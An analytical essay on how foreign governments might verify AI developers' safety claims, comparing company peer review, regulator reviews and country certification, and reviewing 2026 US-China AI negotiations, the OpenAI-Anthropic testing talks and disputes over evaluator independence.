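The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a developer follows the safety practices it claims to. The developer hosts a review that 95 per cent of compliant developers would pass. Non-compliant developers would pass 60 per cent of the time, because the host prepares the documents and chooses the staff.

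It helps to imagine 1,000 such developers, 700 of them compliant.

| | Compliant developers | Non-compliant developers | Share that is compliant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 700 | 300 | 70 |
| Passed the hosted review | 665 | 180 | 79 |
| Also passed an independent check | 632 | 54 | 92 |
| Also passed a check that the host had rigged | 632 | 180 | 78 |

Of the 845 developers that pass the hosted review, 665 are compliant, so a favourable report raises the government's estimate of the probability that a developer is compliant only from 70 to about 79 per cent. A failure would change the estimate more, lowering it to about 23 per cent, because only 35 of the 155 developers that fail are compliant. But the government may never hear about a failure if the host can keep the report secret.

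Reviewers could add an independent check, such as a test of downloaded weights in a foreign laboratory. The check is independent if non-compliant developers that passed the hosted review are no more likely to pass it than other non-compliant developers. If 95 per cent of compliant and 30 per cent of non-compliant developers would pass this check, only 54 of the 180 non-compliant developers that passed the hosted review would also pass it, and the estimate would rise to about 92 per cent.

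If the host can also rig the additional check, all 180 pass it. The estimate is then about 78 per cent, slightly lower than after the hosted review alone, because the additional check has removed a few compliant developers and no others. If the host can rig it for only half of the 180, the estimate is about 84 per cent.

A more suspicious government would need more evidence. If it initially put the chance of compliance at 30 per cent, the hosted review would raise its estimate to about 40 per cent and the independent check to about 68 per cent. That might justify further talks, but it would hardly justify slowing down its own AI companies.

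Different ways of checking a safety claim are not independent if the same people control the evidence. In a closed state, officials may be able to frighten staff before interviews, order the company to rewrite its minutes, and tell the data centre's operator what power readings to report. A foreign government that counted the interviews, minutes and readings as three independent checks would become far more confident than the evidence justified.

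## Proposed review arrangements for AI companies and governments

A foreign government gains little by asking for interviews, minutes and power readings if Chinese officials control all three. It might gain more by changing who does the reviewing and who receives the report. Proposals for AI mostly follow one of three precedents. Companies could review one another, as plant operators do in WANO. Governments could review one another's regulators, as in the IAEA's IRRS missions. An international body could certify whole countries, with trade depending on the result, much as ICAO's audits help to decide where a country's airlines may land.

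| | Company reviews | Regulator reviews | Certification of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | WANO | IRRS | ICAO audits |
| Who reviews | Engineers from other AI developers | Officials from foreign regulators and AI safety institutes | Auditors from an international body |
| Who is admitted | Companies that join | Governments that send an invitation | Any country that wants a certificate |
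| Who reads the result | The company, and perhaps its peers | The host government, which may publish it | All member governments; the public sees the certificate |
| What a bad result costs | Embarrassment and a return visit | A list of recommendations | Lost markets and perhaps lost chips |

None of these exists yet for AI, but companies and governments negotiated over pieces of them in 2026.

### Companies testing each other's models

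In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results that August. In 2026 they came close to a formal agreement to test each other again, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese financial news item, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, summarises the terms. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have used an API to look for weaknesses in the other's models, but only those already on sale, and each promised to keep none of the other's data.

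*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan points to two obstacles. A tester could distil the rival's model from its answers. A company that released a model after a rival had given a written warning of its dangers would also create evidence against itself. Elon Musk, who had suggested a similar idea, said "the liability in that case would be enormous". Either concern could have deterred a company's lawyers, but nobody has shown that either ended this deal. Fear of liability would also give a company a strong reason to fix a fault that a rival had found.

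Even if the companies had signed, they would have learned much less than a WANO team does. WANO's reviewers watch people work, whereas OpenAI's engineers would have seen only the answers of a product that any customer can buy. The contract would mainly have let them ask dangerous questions without losing their accounts and send the results to someone who could act on them. That might well have made the models safer, but the tests would have revealed nothing about how either company guards its weights or controls the models it uses internally, areas where both had serious failures that year.

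Such a deal would be even harder between an American and a Chinese company. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their models in China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China called the accusation "groundless". A Chinese tester who sent Claude thousands of probing questions would appear to be doing much what those companies are accused of.

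The exchange would also be lopsided. American companies can already download many Chinese models and test them without permission, so API access to released models would be worth little to them. They would want to know about unreleased models and internal controls, which a Chinese company would be least willing to show them.

### A standards body and a lawsuit

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing (The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*). OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch the body by early 2027, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI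 and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says they plan to do so without government oversight.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have tentatively named their planned standards body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not get enough support inside the Trump administration.

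The plan's model is FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Brokers generally have to join FINRA to deal with the public, FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a government agency supervises FINRA. The reports on the AI body do not say what enforcement powers it would have. If it has none, a developer could ignore it or never join, just as several reactor startups have so far not joined INPO. It could still help by supplying the common standard that reviewers of AI companies lack.

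Chinese companies have little reason to adopt that standard as it stands. The reports name only American founders, and the chief executive of one of them, Anthropic, wants to keep American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Beijing could easily present the body's rules as another way of holding China back.

The founders may also have trouble with competition law. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors to agree on restraints of trade. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents and rests almost entirely on executives' public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam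 Altman of OpenAI then said his company did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as signs that the companies knew the legal risk.

The suit concerns an alleged slowdown, not mutual testing, and a court may well reject it. Reviewers could reduce the legal risk by not discussing prices, launch dates or product plans. But a reviewer's most valuable advice is sometimes to delay a launch, and when a competitor gives that advice, it starts to resemble the slowdown the plaintiffs allege. AI companies would probably need either a legal exemption or an independent body that employs the reviewers and keeps rivals from seeing each other's reports.

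The American government has reportedly considered a version that would include Chinese companies. In early September an anonymous source told Reuters that Washington had floated asking American and Chinese labs to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The Jerusalem Post republished the story as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. One unnamed source is weak evidence, and the story doesn't include any rules, members or reviewers. Sharing warnings about attacks would be more like the incident reports that WANO members send one another than like peer review. It could help companies defend themselves, but each would still decide what to tell the others.

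### Who controls the auditors' reports

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had privately sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), one of several retellings of the Reuters story, adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators and that OpenAI defended cuts meant to protect confidential information.

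The dispute concerns "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside a company for some time. The companies reasonably fear that these evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. But someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as a trade secret can also be needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

Two of the safeguards under discussion would weaken a review. One would have the company's staff watch the evaluators, and an engineer is less likely to admit in front of a colleague that a test was rushed. The other would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That protects secrets, but WANO's reviewers are useful largely because they know how other plants do the same job. A waiting period between companies would protect most secrets while still letting evaluators gain experience.

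Some critics doubt that the evaluators are independent even when nobody edits their reports. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, as closely tied to the AI industry through donors and former staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the group's conflict-of-interest rules overlook recent jobs at an AI company, past consulting and pending job offers, and cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much AI safety work.

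These ties don't show that any particular report is wrong, and the prospect of METR's review helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. The IAEA also depends on its hosts' goodwill, but its reviewers usually have permanent jobs to return to at foreign plants or regulators, whereas an AI evaluator may hope to work next for the company under review.

In China, the state could make its own cuts to the report in addition to the company's. Reviewers could make these cuts visible by agreeing with the host beforehand that it may correct factual errors and remove listed kinds of secrets, but must mark each removal. If outsiders could see that the company had blacked out most of the chapter on incidents, they would at least know to ask about incidents.

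### Governments reviewing each other's AI regulators

A review modelled on IRRS would send foreign officials to the Cyberspace Administration of China or to the state institutes that test models. Without needing access to model weights, they could ask how many examiners can judge a test for biological risks, what happens when a company fails a test, and whether the agency has ever refused to register a model that a powerful firm wanted to release. China has hosted similar reviews of its nuclear regulator since 2000, so its officials know the process and could tell their superiors that the reviews have not harmed the country.

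The nearest thing to such a review in the current talks is a modest exchange of information. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials could do this by sending each other slides, but in a review they would also check whether the other side followed the practices it described.

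Reviewers should therefore insist on visiting companies as well as the regulator, as the IAEA team did in Beijing. A company's staff could tell the reviewers how long the regulator spent on the company's last model and which dangers it asked about.

The United States would probably have to accept the same treatment, and it has less regulation for reviewers to examine. No American agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, so Chinese reviewers might reasonably report that there was no regulator to review. An administration that dislikes regulation would be unlikely to welcome that finding in an international report.

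Reviews of Chinese AI regulators also raise a moral problem that nuclear reviews don't. A better nuclear regulator makes reactors safer and does little else, but the agency that registers Chinese chatbots also enforces political censorship. If foreign experts helped it test models more thoroughly, it might use the same methods to detect forbidden political opinions as well as dangerous chemical information. Reviewers could limit the harm by refusing to cover content rules and working mainly with the institutes that test for catastrophic risks, though they could not control how their hosts later used the methods.

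### Spies and export licences

Intelligence agencies on both sides would like to have someone on the review team, and each side's security service would assume the other had succeeded. That suspicion alone can keep people from talking. Hosts could reduce it by vetting reviewers and choosing them from third countries such as Singapore. But when a host rejects a reviewer, distrustful outsiders can't tell whether it suspected spying or wanted to avoid expert scrutiny.

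Export controls could stop honest reviewers too. Under American rules, giving controlled technical information to a foreigner can count as an export even if nothing crosses a border. A reviewer would need to know whether explaining to Moonshot's engineers how to remove a dangerous skill from a model required a licence. China's draft controls on AI technology could create the same doubt for Chinese engineers answering a reviewer's questions. The two governments could avoid obstacles like the one Framatome met at Taishan by exempting a list of safety subjects in advance, and reviewers could rely mostly on published methods.

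### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Its auditors would check whether a government enforced agreed safety standards on its own developers. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The idea comes from ICAO and similar bodies.

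The scheme's advantage over the alternatives is that a bad result has consequences. Companies that wanted to export would press their own government to pass the audit, as Thai airlines had reason to do. The scheme would also expose relatively few secrets, since auditors would mostly examine the regulator and would not generally need to see model weights.

But the import ban would be hard to enforce. An aircraft's registration number shows which country is responsible for it, but nothing on a car shows which AI model helped design its brakes. The ban would be even harder to enforce for open-weight models, because a company in a certified country can download a Chinese model and run it there without any goods passing through customs.

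The offer of chips may also fail to persuade China to seek a certificate. The United States already restricts chip exports for strategic reasons, and tightened the rules again three days before the November summit. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they developed their own. Beijing has nothing to gain from the certificate if Washington would withhold better chips even from a China with excellent safety rules. Access to American chips will also matter less to Beijing if Chinese chips improve.

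Certification works best on countries like Thailand, which need foreign customers and cannot easily replace them. China is much larger, and Russia accepted an ICAO warning rather than give up something it valued more. A smaller closed state such as the United Arab Emirates, which wants to host data centres with American chips, is a far more promising candidate. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a certificate would give no assurance about a model that a government had built for its army.

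### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September 2026. Many supporters of such oversight point to the IAEA, and critics have several objections.

The best-known objection to applying nuclear-style inspection to AI is that inspectors cannot weigh software as they weigh uranium. The IAEA can also define failure, because it treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, while nobody can name the amount of computing that makes a model dangerous. Advocates reply that advanced AI needs chips and large buildings, which inspectors can count. This is only a partial answer, because better methods let developers do more with fewer chips.

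Critics also object that the IAEA's safeguards bind the nuclear powers much more loosely than other countries. An AI agency built the same way would check Brazil thoroughly but barely check the United States and China, which make the most powerful AI models. This objection is hard to answer if the agency is based on safeguards. The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a better precedent because it requires the United States, China and Russia to submit reports and answer questions.

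Negotiating review arrangements could also take too long. Governments took more than a decade after founding the IAEA to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while AI companies release new models every few months. But governments can act quickly when they are frightened and the commitment is small. After Chernobyl, two conventions were ready within five months of the accident.

The review by Hatz (2025) sorts the 43 works into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments, partly because an objection that is decisive in one area, such as the difficulty of measuring software, may be irrelevant in another. Hatz concludes that the nuclear comparison can be useful even though the technologies differ, partly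 because it includes warnings about what failed. The comparison also makes radical proposals seem respectable, which helps only if the proposals are good.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, China then announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, without giving a date, and the United States at first issued no similar statement. Even so, scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) wrote that the meeting had helped to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks and that the long-term prospects for cooperation remained promising.

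The two sides became more specific in September. After meeting China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on the 20th, Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, which is standard diplomatic language. After President Xi's visit to the White House later that week, the administration published a fact sheet confirming a regular dialogue, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the fact sheet did not explain what kind of incident would require a call or what the caller would have to disclose. In mid-November nobody had said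 publicly who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

At their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety management but gives no details of the guardrails. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

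The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans in charge of military decisions. Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices. Self-policing by labs does not appear in what the governments announced. Lim and Kok quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who doubts that the alert system will do much to reduce competition between companies. None of the announced terms would send a foreign reviewer into a company or a regulator.

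Each government says the other makes cooperation difficult. Trump has resisted new guardrails to preserve America's lead, and in Shenzhen he opposed global AI rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent maintains that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

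China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (ABC News). But Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security forum in Beijing that week that there was "a growing need" for cooperation. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University supported the alert system because it doesn't require the two countries to trust each other first, only to admit that they share some weaknesses (Lim and Kok).

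Sun is probably right about why the alert system came first, just as early notification came first after Chernobyl. But a warning channel can fail when it is needed. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

### What China might accept

China would most readily accept reviews of its regulators. It has hosted such reviews for nuclear power and aviation, it could use the advice, and it could keep foreigners away from its companies' most valuable secrets. That secrecy would also limit what Washington learned. Washington could find out which dangers Chinese regulators test for, how many experts they employ and whether their rules apply to models used inside a company, but not whether DeepSeek had followed those rules in a given month.

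Two changes to the IRRS method would make the result more informative. First, the reviewers could choose one recent release from a list of all the models registered in the past year, follow its paperwork from the first test to the final approval, and visit the developer. The host would not know the choice in advance, so it would have to put the records for every model in order. Second, both governments could receive the full report at the same time as the host, before anyone negotiated over the public version. China might refuse either condition, but neither requires it to reveal weights or code.

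Reviews by companies could improve practice more than reviews by officials, because engineers who build models would notice faults that officials miss. Beijing might allow them among Chinese companies, or with reviewers from friendly countries. The industry alliance behind the Chinese companies' safety commitments could organise the visits. If the alliance kept its findings private, however, Washington would learn little beyond the fact that the reviews had taken place. Beijing has the same problem with American companies as long as those companies control what their evaluators publish.

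Of the proposed arrangements, China is least likely to accept certification by an outside body, at least while the United States withholds the chips that might reward it. A rival would learn the most from certification, because other governments could read the findings and would know that refusing had consequences. Even then, an auditor would be judging the Chinese government's oversight, and a company could still be hiding something from its regulator.
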